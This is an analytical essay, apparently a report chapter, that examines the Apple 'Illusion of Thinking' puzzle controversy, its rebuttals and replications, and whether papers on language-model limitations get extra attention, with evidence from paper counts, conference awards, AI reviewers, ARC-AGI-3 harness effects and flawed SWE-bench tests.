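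Results on two larger puzzles are harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves before its first mistake with ten discs, but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins by moving the top ten to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the ten-disc solution. A model that followed the standard method and made errors at a constant rate should have got about equally far in both. Unless the difference was due to chance, the error rate depended on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves. One possible reason is that the models wrote less reasoning for very large puzzles.

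The River Crossing results also show that length isn't the only source of difficulty. Claude almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move crossing with three pairs, typically by the fourth move. A model would have to get nearly one move in five wrong to succeed only a tenth of the time on 11 moves. Lawsen points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. Apple's team offers another reason for the failures, that larger River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. Its paper therefore compares sizes of the same puzzle more than it compares different puzzles.

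To answer the argument about random sampling, the researchers set R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable token. It still collapsed, and slightly earlier, failing the eight-disc puzzle that it had sometimes solved with sampling. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause of the collapse.

But the test does not rule out compounding errors in general, because a model's most probable token can still be wrong at one step in a hundred. Since attempts at temperature zero are nearly identical, running 25 of them provides little more information than running one. On Blocks World, R1 collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero. With normal sampling, it solved the four-block puzzle 44.1% of the time and did not collapse until 30 blocks.

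### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat that holds two people can take at most three pairs across, and one that holds three can take at most five. With room for four or more, the puzzle can be solved for any number of pairs.

Apple's researchers used a two-person boat for puzzles with two or three pairs and a three-person boat for puzzles with more. This made every puzzle with six or more pairs impossible, and since the simulator could accept only a complete solution, any answer to those puzzles scored zero. Kambhampati's group had also given models impossible planning problems, but it did so deliberately and gave credit for noticing that they were impossible. Lawsen adds that Apple penalised models for correctly recognising that a puzzle had no solution, but gives no example of a model doing this.

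The error invalidates those items, but the collapse remains. As msukhareva points out, accuracy had already crashed at three pairs, which is a solvable puzzle.

Lawsen found a smaller problem in Blocks World. The prompt, as the comment quotes it, asked for the "minimum sequence of moves". Finding any solution is easy, but finding the shortest can be very hard, and the simulator did not require it. A model that followed the instruction might have wasted effort proving its solution was the shortest. The prompt in Apple's revised paper leaves out the word "minimum". Neither side measured how much difference the wording made.

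### Writing a program instead of the moves

Lawsen also ran a small experiment, asking models for a function in Lua, a programming language, that would print the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Listing the 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges in a footnote that the budget did not allow enough trials for a reliable estimate.

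The result shows that the models could produce a correct general method, which is evidence that they had some grasp of the puzzle. It does not show that they could carry out the method, since a computer does that when it runs the program. The models also may not have worked the method out themselves, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and msukhareva thinks they almost certainly recalled the code from memory.

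Apple's team replied along similar lines, comparing the models to a student who wants to use software in an exam that tests integration by hand. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the subject. The team also asked how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex programs. That argument is weaker, because programmers often write programs for calculations they could not do by hand without mistakes.

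The two sides' experiments agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Lawsen found that models could state the method, and Apple found that including the method in the prompt did not help them list the moves. Both results would make sense if the models already knew the method but failed to carry out its steps.

Apple's researchers tried to answer this by repeating their test with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less well known. The models again failed at about the same sizes. But the pseudocode for this puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking* tries each possible move and goes back whenever it reaches a dead end. A computer can do this easily, but a model following it in writing would still have to search through many wrong paths, so the test does not isolate the ability to carry out known steps.

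### Corrections on both sides

Apple's team replied to critics in an appendix to the revised paper. The team removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. It acknowledged the concern about output length. For River Crossing, it wrote that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, where a boat for four becomes the best choice, but it did not say plainly that these River Crossing puzzles had been impossible. The abstract still describes a "complete accuracy collapse".

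Lawsen also had to correct the comment. The first version assumed that a model would write out the whole list of moves so far after every move, so the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves. A 64,000-token limit would then allow only six or seven discs, almost exactly where the models Apple tested collapsed. Other people pointed out that models do not write this way, and on the corrected assumption the limit is 12 discs. The formula had also used 10 tokens per move where the text said five. The corrected comment still concludes that the failures reflect constraints on length, although the new calculation supports this much less.

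A reader's comment under msukhareva's post quotes Lawsen as saying that the rebuttal was a joke and that its first author's name should have made this fairly clear. The objection about impossible puzzles was correct either way, and Apple changed its experiment after critics raised it.

### A replication in Madrid

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting 10 times. They work at CSIC-UPM, a robotics centre in Madrid, and had some funding from Google's charity, Google.org, which they say had no role in the research.

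For the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, starting each time from the position it had reached, so no single answer was long. It still failed consistently from about eight discs, and the number of tokens per request fell at that size, much as Apple had reported. This is further evidence that output length was not the cause. But all 255 moves for eight discs still had to be right, so the test cannot distinguish a deeper difficulty with the puzzle from small errors adding up.

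In another version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. This did worse, and the trouble started at four discs, a puzzle that takes only 15 moves. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress. Since a single copy did better, these failures are better evidence about the arrangement than about the model.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested River Crossing using only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that large makes the puzzle simple, because one pair can ferry the others across, a pair at a time, without separating anyone from their agent. The solution repeats this pattern for 197 crossings. The model could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern was simple, so length alone does not explain its failures in the Tower of Hanoi.

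The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat that size, puzzles with more than five pairs can't be solved, and very few sequences of crossings work for four or five. The model used the most tokens on these puzzles and succeeded least often. It had little trouble with puzzles that had a boat for two. These can be solved only with three pairs or fewer, so they presumably include the one that the models Apple tested had failed to solve.

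The team concluded that a puzzle's difficulty depends more on its structure than its size. Their results support this, although in their discussion they mistakenly describe puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having many solutions, when by their own condition these puzzles have none.

### One move at a time

A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi by listing every move in one answer must also keep track of where the discs are. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement by connecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that stored the current state of the puzzle. The model made one move at a time and saw the result before choosing the next, and the program blocked illegal moves.

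The models still collapsed, and with fewer discs than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They tended to return to earlier positions and repeat the same moves. The researchers concluded that the models were following fixed patterns instead of reasoning. But the researchers ran each setting only once, used at most eight discs, and gave the program only to models without extended reasoning. When reasoning models wrote the whole solution, they did better than ordinary ones before collapsing too.

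In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin reported the opposite result in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER calls a language model separately for each move and gives it only the information it needs for that move, whereas the models in Su and colleagues' test saw the full history of their moves every time.

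MAKER also samples each move several times and accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of any other. It discards answers that show signs of error, such as the wrong format. If each vote has probability *p* of being right and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). When *p* is 99%, a run of a million moves will almost certainly fail without voting. With a lead of three votes, about one move in a million goes wrong, and the whole puzzle is solved about a third of the time. With a lead of four, it is solved about 99% of the time.

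Small models without extended reasoning were enough. This is strong evidence that such models can make the individual moves of a very large puzzle, and that accumulated errors are a serious obstacle when one model writes everything out. It does not show that a model could solve the puzzle alone, because the researchers had already divided the task into steps and the voting system corrected the mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues do not address whether any of this counts as reasoning.

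Voting works only if a model's mistakes vary. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, found that in Checker Jumping they often do not. They gave several models a method for choosing each move, so the models only had to carry it out. When o4-mini made one move per call in Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 discs, its error rate was at most 8% on any step. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few, where extra votes only confirmed the wrong answer.

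The most common mistake was in copying the board, not in choosing a move. When a move lengthened a long row of identical letters, such as those for a block of red checkers, o4-mini often left one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, since each disc in the Tower of Hanoi already has its own number, but they did not test this. The problem appeared with 12 or more checkers of each colour, so it does not explain why the models Apple tested failed with only four.

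Their own system, LEAD, asks for the next eight moves when repeated answers disagree, and compares predictions that start from neighbouring positions. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 of each, which take 323. A 195-move solution took o4-mini about 7 million tokens on average, more than 100 times what Apple had allowed for an answer.

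Different models also went wrong at different steps. If the puzzle itself or a limit common to all such models had caused the mistakes, they should have overlapped much more. This counts against a single fundamental barrier, at least for carrying out a known method.

### Newer models and what remains of the finding

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. Every model still failed at some level of difficulty on most of the puzzles, though that level varied widely. In the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at a level where the other four, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 Pro, had collapsed. In Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro succeeded up to a higher level than the others. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained accurate throughout,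 while the other models often collapsed from the second level on.

These results are weaker evidence than Apple's because they are passes and failures at numbered levels, which are hard to match to Apple's values of *N*. An answer in the wrong format also counted as a failure. The researchers infer that reasoning models rely on brittle rules of thumb, because they expect real reasoning to decline gradually as puzzles grow. But their own formula for success on long puzzles, in which small errors compound, predicts a rapid decline for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes, however it reasons.

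The best-supported finding in *The Illusion of Thinking* is also its most modest one, that reasoning models in early 2025 became unreliable on puzzles of moderate length when they had to write out every move without tools, even when they probably knew the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the Tower of Hanoi at about the same size as the models Apple tested, and Su and colleagues found a similar collapse when they repeated the test with R1 and Claude. Researchers in Madrid also observed the drop in the amount of reasoning, but nobody has shown whether it causes the collapse.

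The paper's broader conclusion, that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier, has held up less well. Such a barrier should stay in roughly the same place as models improve. In planning tests without tools, Corrêa and colleagues found that leading 2025 models wrote several valid plans of more than 500 moves, about twice the length of the eight-disc solution that Apple's models rarely completed. Those plans were for different puzzles, so they do not prove that the same models could solve a nine-disc Tower of Hanoi. But they make it hard to believe that a few hundred dependent steps are beyond a reasoning model.

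Neither side compared the models with people. Someone who could explain perfectly how to solve the Tower of Hanoi could probably still make a mistake when writing out 255 moves by hand, especially without real pegs to check them on. Such a mistake would be poor evidence that the person could not reason. Apple's strongest evidence of something more than carelessness is therefore the three-pair River Crossing, where the models went wrong within a few moves. But Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently had little difficulty with that puzzle later the same year.

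## Evidence that limitation papers get extra attention

Apple's puzzle paper went viral even though its broadest conclusion went well beyond its evidence. But one popular paper isn't enough to show a bias. Showing one would require evidence that people publish, cite or share findings of failure more than equally sound findings of success.

The comparison has to allow for soundness because better papers can attract more citations. Suppose that sound papers get 100 citations each and weak ones get 20, whatever they report. If 60% of limitation papers are sound but only 30% of papers reporting success are, limitation papers will average 68 citations and the others 44. Someone who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that readers prefer papers about limitations, when the difference comes entirely from soundness.

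An experiment could test whether reviewers favor papers that report limitations. Researchers would write two versions of one paper, identical except that the model passes the test in one and fails it in the other, and send them to different reviewers. If reviewers scored the failing version higher, the quality of the method could not be the reason. Reviewers might reasonably value the more surprising result, so the experiment would need both tests that people expected models to pass and tests that they expected models to fail.

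The available data are cruder. They include a large count of papers about limits, public reactions to the Apple paper, lists of conference awards, a simulation of AI reviewers, and complaints from researchers who write critiques.

### A count of papers about limits

Kostikova and colleagues found that over 30% of papers on language models in early 2025 discussed limitations. They collected about 246,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, most of them from the preprint server arXiv and the rest from leading conferences and a journal, and narrowed these to 64,110 with a keyword search. They then used Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's language models, to rate from 0 to 5 how fully each abstract discussed the limits of language models.

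To check Llama's ratings, the researchers rated 445 of the abstracts themselves. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, Llama's agreement with their ratings was 0.74, and their agreement with each other was 0.75.

| Rating | What the abstract does | Rated by people | Rated by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not mention language models | 62 | 12,277 |
| 1 | Mentions models but not their limits | 106 | 12,430 |
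| 2 | Mentions a limit briefly, for example to justify a new method | 169 | 24,721 |
| 3 | Discusses one or two limits, but not as its main subject | 62 | 7,331 |
| 4 | Makes several limits a major focus | 37 | 6,758 |
| 5 | Is entirely about limits | 9 | 559 |

The final count of 14,648 papers on limits includes only those rated 3 or higher, which leaves out brief mentions. But about half of them are rated exactly 3, which means that limits are not their main subject. The other 7,317 make limits a major or sole focus. They are 14% of the roughly 51,800 papers that Llama judged to mention language models. In the sample that people rated, the share was 12% (46 of 383).

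If the mix of ratings was the same in early 2025, counting only papers that focus on limits would lower the share from over 30% to about 15%. The true share may be lower still, because Llama's errors tended to be overestimates. The total number of papers is also slightly uncertain, because one passage in the survey gives figures that add up to 11,120 instead of 14,648. Those figures are probably left over from an earlier version.

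The survey also uses "limits" broadly, to cover bias, privacy, security and computing costs. One of its examples describes a new method of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce harmful text that its developer trained it to refuse. The method worked 92% of the time. Such a paper reports a weakness in the models' safeguards, but it also warns of danger and is a success for the people who invented the method.

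The total count is therefore weaker evidence about failures of reasoning or generalization than it seems. Among arXiv papers on limits, the share that discussed generalization fell from around 35% in 2022 to 20%, while the shares for security and for alignment with human values rose. The share for reasoning showed no clear trend, so the number of papers on reasoning failures grew at about the same rate as the number of limitation papers overall.

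In early 2022, about 10% of papers on language models discussed limits at a rating of 3 or more, and by 2025 about a third did. Among all the papers the researchers collected from arXiv, the share on language models grew nearly eightfold, and the share on the models' limits grew 28-fold.

The number of limitation papers could have grown without any preference for findings of failure. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people began using language models for purposes nobody had tested. Researchers then had more failures to find and better reasons to look for them. Kostikova and colleagues suggest that early enthusiasm gave way to a more critical view as the field matured. They counted papers but did not compare how often people cited findings of failure and findings of success.

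Part of the growth in "limitation" papers may also come from the incentive to report that a method works. The most common rating, given to nearly half of the papers on language models, is for mentioning a limit only briefly. If many of these papers do so to justify a new method, as in the survey's own example, this fits the suggestion by the reader who criticised Bowman's draft that people with a new method want existing ones to look poor. A paper that describes a failure and then presents a fix is reporting a success, and some papers with a rating of 3 probably follow the same pattern.

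### Reactions to the Apple paper

The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal both covered *The Illusion of Thinking*, and well-known critics of language models promoted it. Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, an essay that appeared first in his newsletter and then on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. He presented the results as support for an argument he had made since 1998, that neural networks generalize badly beyond the kind of data they learned from.

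The essay's title is a question, but its text is more confident. Marcus wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad ability at a human level or above, "seem truly remote". He acknowledged that the paper's argument has a weakness, because many people also make mistakes with eight discs. He answered that people invented computers to do such tasks reliably, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability.

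That answer supports the claim that models are unreliable, but not the claim that they can't reason. Even Marcus's account was less sweeping than "knockout blow" suggests, since he expected language models to remain useful for at least another decade, especially for coding, brainstorming and writing.

Willison, who follows the field closely, thought the Apple paper got "way more attention than it warranted", as he wrote in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He thought its title appealed to people who already believed that language models were overhyped.

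Willison's account is better evidence of how the paper spread than of how much attention it deserved. He had only skimmed it, and he had seen enough convincing rebuttals that he didn't think it worth examining further. He said the experiment made puzzles harder until the models ran out of output tokens, but the models began to fail well before that point. This defence of the models, like Apple's conclusion, had spread further than the evidence supported.

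Lawsen's comment is a clearer case, because readers treated it as a serious rebuttal even though it was reportedly a joke and its first version miscalculated the effect of the token limit. People who wanted to defend language models had a reason to share it, just as critics had a reason to share the original paper.

The two bloggers also disagreed about why the Apple paper mattered. Willison cared about whether language models are useful today, and he already found them useful whether or not they could solve the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus wanted to challenge claims that AGI was imminent. For someone interested in those claims, an unexpected failure on a simple puzzle is important news, so the paper's popularity need not reflect a bias.

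Citation and view counts for the Apple paper, Lawsen's comment and the Madrid replication would show whether the corrections reached as many people as the original claim. But corrections to a famous success may also reach fewer people, so showing a bias towards claims of failure would require the same comparison for successes of similar importance, such as the olympiad gold medals that OpenAI and Google announced the following month.

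### Conference awards

Limitation papers have also won several awards. In 2023, NeurIPS gave one to the paper that called emergent abilities a possible mirage. According to Globerson and colleagues, it was one of six winners among the 3,540 papers accepted that year.

NeurIPS (2025) named four best papers and three runners-up. One runner-up, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, examined a popular way to train reasoning models, in which software checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Yang Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The researchers concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already reach but didn't give them fundamentally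 new ways to reason.

The award committee praised this as a "critically important negative finding". But like the paper on emergence, it implies that weaker models are more capable than people had thought. If a model can solve a problem in one of many attempts before the training, its score on a single attempt underestimates what it can do.

Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, named two outstanding papers and one honourable mention. One of the outstanding papers, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models become less capable and less reliable when instructions are incomplete and the conversation continues over several messages. The committee discussed how dated the tested models were, but judged that the conclusions still applied to the best models. Its announcement cites no test of newer models, and Bowman had warned against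 basing claims about current models on an old model's failure. The committee also valued the test itself, which researchers can run on newer models.

| Conference | Awards to new papers | Clearest limitation paper | Less clear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 6 | Emergence as a mirage | DecodingTrust, on toxic output, privacy leaks and other risks in GPT models |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 7 | Limits of reinforcement learning | Artificial Hivemind, on the similarity of models' answers to open questions |
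| ICLR 2026 | 3 | Models lost in conversation | None |

Three of the 16 awards, or 19%, went to clear limitation papers. Including the less clear cases raises the share to 31%. About nine of the 16 winning papers were about language models, so clear limitation papers won about a third of those awards. The other winners included a paper on climate simulation and one that solved a 30-year-old problem in learning theory.

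Three of nine awards is a higher share than the 14% of language model papers in the survey that focus on limits. But if each award had a 14% chance of going to a limitation paper, such papers would win three or more of the nine about 12% of the time. Even that calculation overstates the evidence for a bias, because it covers only conferences where a limitation paper is known to have won, which makes such wins look more common than they are.

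A fair count would cover every award at the main conferences over several years. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) lists two outstanding research papers. One is about efficient sampling. The other, *The Flexibility Trap*, questions the value of letting diffusion language models generate text in any order. It criticises a supposed advantage of one kind of model, so whether it counts as a limitation paper depends on how strict the definition is.

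Award committees also try to choose good papers, and Kamath and colleagues praised the experimental design of the paper on conversations. The organisers used reviewers' scores and recommendations to draw up a list of 36 candidates, and committee members consulted experts on each paper before choosing five finalists. It would be better to compare the winners with those 36 candidates. If limitation papers made up a much larger share of the winners, the final selection might have favoured them, but with only three winners a year, it would take many years of results to find out.

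One of the award winners, the paper on reinforcement learning, has also been cited often. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks it as the third most influential paper from NeurIPS 2025, based on citations in papers and patents. But a ranking of the most-cited papers can't show whether a typical limitation paper gets more citations than a typical paper reporting a success.

### AI reviewers and critical papers

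Some evidence suggests the opposite. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference with language models as reviewers. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had an AI system write competing papers on the same topics. To save time, the system predicted experimental results instead of running experiments. The AI reviewers still accepted 78% of its papers and only 49% of those by people.

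The human papers that scored badly were disproportionately about bias, risks, attacks and limitations. Human papers tended to score lower the more negative keywords their abstracts contained, but the AI papers' scores rose with the number of such words. The AI system wrote positively even about negative subjects, so the reviewers may have disliked a negative tone more than a finding of failure.

The simulation also gave authors up to five chances to revise a rejected paper. By the third round, the AI reviewers had accepted every AI paper, but after the sixth they still rejected 5% of the human papers. Li and colleagues argue that the AI reviewers undervalued these rejected papers, since human reviewers at ICLR had scored them around 5 out of 10 and the conference had accepted one. But 5 is a middling score, so some of the papers may have been weak.

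The result is a correlation in a small sample. The researchers did not test the same paper with both a positive and a negative finding, and their group of critical papers included warnings about danger as well as reports of failure. The AI reviewers were also imperfect substitutes for people. When the researchers tested them on 100 other ICLR submissions, half of them accepted, the reviewers' scores predicted the conference's decision 73.7% of the time.

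The simulation provides little evidence about what human reviewers prefer, but it matters in practice because, as Li and colleagues note, some reviewers delegate their reviews to language models even when a conference forbids it. If those models give critical papers lower scores, limitation papers could fare worse in review but still be popular with readers.

### Whether researchers gain from writing critiques

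Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning conferences reward critical work too little. They propose a separate track for "refutations and critiques", with its own standards for reviewers and links from each critique to the paper it criticises. They say critiques are often harder to get through review because many reviewers don't care about the criticised work and a few have ties to it.

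One researcher found that a new optimizer (a procedure for adjusting a network during training) seemed better than the usual one only because its inventors had tuned the usual one badly. He reported this on Twitter but didn't write a paper, because he thought the field would not value one. The online journal *Distill* published a response to a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. The response has 2% as many citations as the original.

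The 2% figure is hard to interpret. The original paper introduced an idea that other researchers could build on, and a short response to it would probably have drawn far fewer citations even if it had agreed. Showing that the field undervalues criticism would require comparing critical responses with supportive ones of similar length and quality. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce.

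Conferences do reward some criticism, including work by Schaeffer and colleagues. Three of them wrote the critique of emergent abilities that won an award in 2023, and their proposal mentions a critique of reinforcement learning research that won one in 2021. NeurIPS accepted the proposal for its position paper track, according to the conference's page for the paper, and NeurIPS's *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* (2025) lists it as one of three papers for a panel discussion. But these successes don't show how many good critiques reviewers rejected or researchers never wrote.

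If reviewers hold critical papers to a higher standard than others, the critical papers that get published will be better on average and should attract more citations. Someone who looked only at published papers might then see a preference for criticism, even though reviewers had been biased against it.

The proposal is also about critiques of papers, which differ from papers about the limits of models. Some of the claims it criticises were of success, such as the claim that a method protected the privacy of training data. Others were of failure. A paper in *Nature* and several well-cited conference papers had promoted the view that models would rapidly get worse as developers trained them on text from earlier models. Later work, including some by members of the same group, found little or no deterioration under the more realistic assumption that the training data also included real text.

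In that case, refuting a paper meant defending the abilities of models. The same was true when Ivanova and colleagues, whom Schaeffer and colleagues also cite, criticised GSM-Symbolic on statistical grounds. If researchers get little credit for refutations, exaggerated findings of failure may go uncorrected for as long as exaggerated successes. The complaint that conferences undervalue critiques is therefore compatible with a bias in favour of limitation papers, and may help explain how such a bias could persist.

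## How the pull towards limits interacts with hype and alarm

Companies and inventors have reasons to report success, but even if readers favour limitation papers, the two biases usually don't cancel out. An invented example shows why.

Suppose many teams measure how much a new training method improves a model's reasoning. The true effect is 0, but each team's result contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Teams that hope the method works publish only results above +1, and teams that hope it fails publish only results below −1. Each group publishes about 16% of its results. The first group's published results average about +1.5, which is the height of the normal curve at 1 divided by the share of results above 1 (0.242/0.159). The second group's average is about −1.5.

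The published results average 0, which is the true value. But each one is off by more than 1, and someone who read only one camp's papers would be off by about 1.5. Someone who read both camps' papers might conclude that the method greatly helps some models and harms others.

The pooled average is correct only because the camps publish equally often and the true effect lies exactly halfway between their cutoffs. If there are three success papers for every limitation paper, the average rises to about 0.76. If the true effect is instead 0.5 and both camps run the same number of studies, results above +1 are nearly five times as common as results below −1, and the published average is about 1.1, more than twice the true effect.

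Larger studies would help more than a balance of opposing camps. Nine times as much data would cut the noise to a third, and if the true effect were 0, only about one result in 740 would exceed +1. The camps would then have almost nothing to publish unless they were willing to report that the method does very little.

Papers that report real successes and papers that report limitations seldom measure the same quantity, so readers can't simply average their results. The two kinds of finding also influence each other, because a well-known failure gives researchers something to fix and makes a later success more impressive.

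### From below 1% to 99.9% in six months

The reversal curse led Golovneva and colleagues to propose a new training method. A benchmark can create a similar opportunity for new work if models do very badly on it at first. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of machine intelligence, released 135 simple games for AI systems, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model had scored below 1%.

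The foundation said that humans could solve 100% of the games, but that figure and the models' scores measure different things. The human figure means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. To score a model on each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model used, then squares the result. A model that takes five times as many actions as the human gets 4% for the level, and the foundation stops it at about that point to save money.

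Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total. A model that took five times as many actions as a human would score about 0.3% if it finished only the first level of every game, and 4% if it finished every level. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. The models were far behind people in March, but not as far as the gap between 1% and 100% suggested.

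Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Reported by | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch, as revised in April) | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard software | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with its developer's memory features | September 2026 | 99.9% |

In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called a score of 7.8% on a set of games both scandalously good and scandalously bad. It was about 18 times the score of OpenAI's previous model, but he thought most people could beat the games fairly easily.

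OpenAI found the score puzzling because the same model had finished commercial video games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blamed much of the failure on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

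The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5's official score came from the harder private games, so the comparison does not show which model was better.

The foundation had a good reason for using plain software. In early tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one public game without special software and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. The harness had apparently supplied a strategy for some games that did not transfer to others. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, replied to OpenAI that he accepted general settings that every customer can use, but not software built for the test.

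In September ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, which allows a fair comparison between companies' models. The other harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, including retained reasoning. Astra's 99.9% score with this second harness is legitimate because it shows what a customer could get, but it measures the model together with those features.

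Many people nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's score came from the standard harness, and admits that the site had made the same mistake. That harness had understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, which made Astra's improvement look larger. With the standard harness for both, Astra scored eight times as much as its predecessor, rather than almost 13 times. If retained reasoning and summaries would also have tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the private games, the fair comparison for 99.9% would have been roughly 23%.

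Targeted training may also have inflated the higher scores. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games was public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests the company may have trained it for this kind of puzzle. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less, and did worse than that model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with targeted training but don't prove it, and the foundation credits Opus 5's score to better reasoning.

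The foundation measures what models still can't do as well as people, and it builds a new test when they catch up on the old one. Its tests will therefore tend to show models failing strikingly at launch and succeeding later. But it published the success too, reporting that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although it had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. It also declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals.

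### Checking only the tests a model fails

OpenAI investigated its low score because it was surprising. That is reasonable, but a developer that examines only the tests its models fail will correct errors that lower their scores and miss errors that raise them.

An earlier case involved OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. A model receives a description of a fault in real software and has to change the code, which is then checked with tests the model can't see. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark explained the slowdown.

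OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 cases, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description had not asked for. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

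The 59.4% figure covers only problems that o3 often failed, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. The 82 known flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set. If no model could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could honestly get would be about 84%, not far above the record. The apparent slowdown was therefore poor evidence that models had reached a limit.

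But tests can also accept wrong solutions, and nobody would find these by examining failures. Let *c* be the share of problems a model truly solves, *r* the share of its correct solutions that the tests reject, and *a* the share of its wrong solutions that they accept. Its score is *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*. Removing only the false rejections makes *r* zero, and the score becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*, which can never be lower than the truth. With invented values of 80% for *c*, 10% for *r* and 30% for *a*, the results are:

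| What someone checks | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| Only failures | 86% |
| Only successes | 72% |
| Both | 80% (the truth) |

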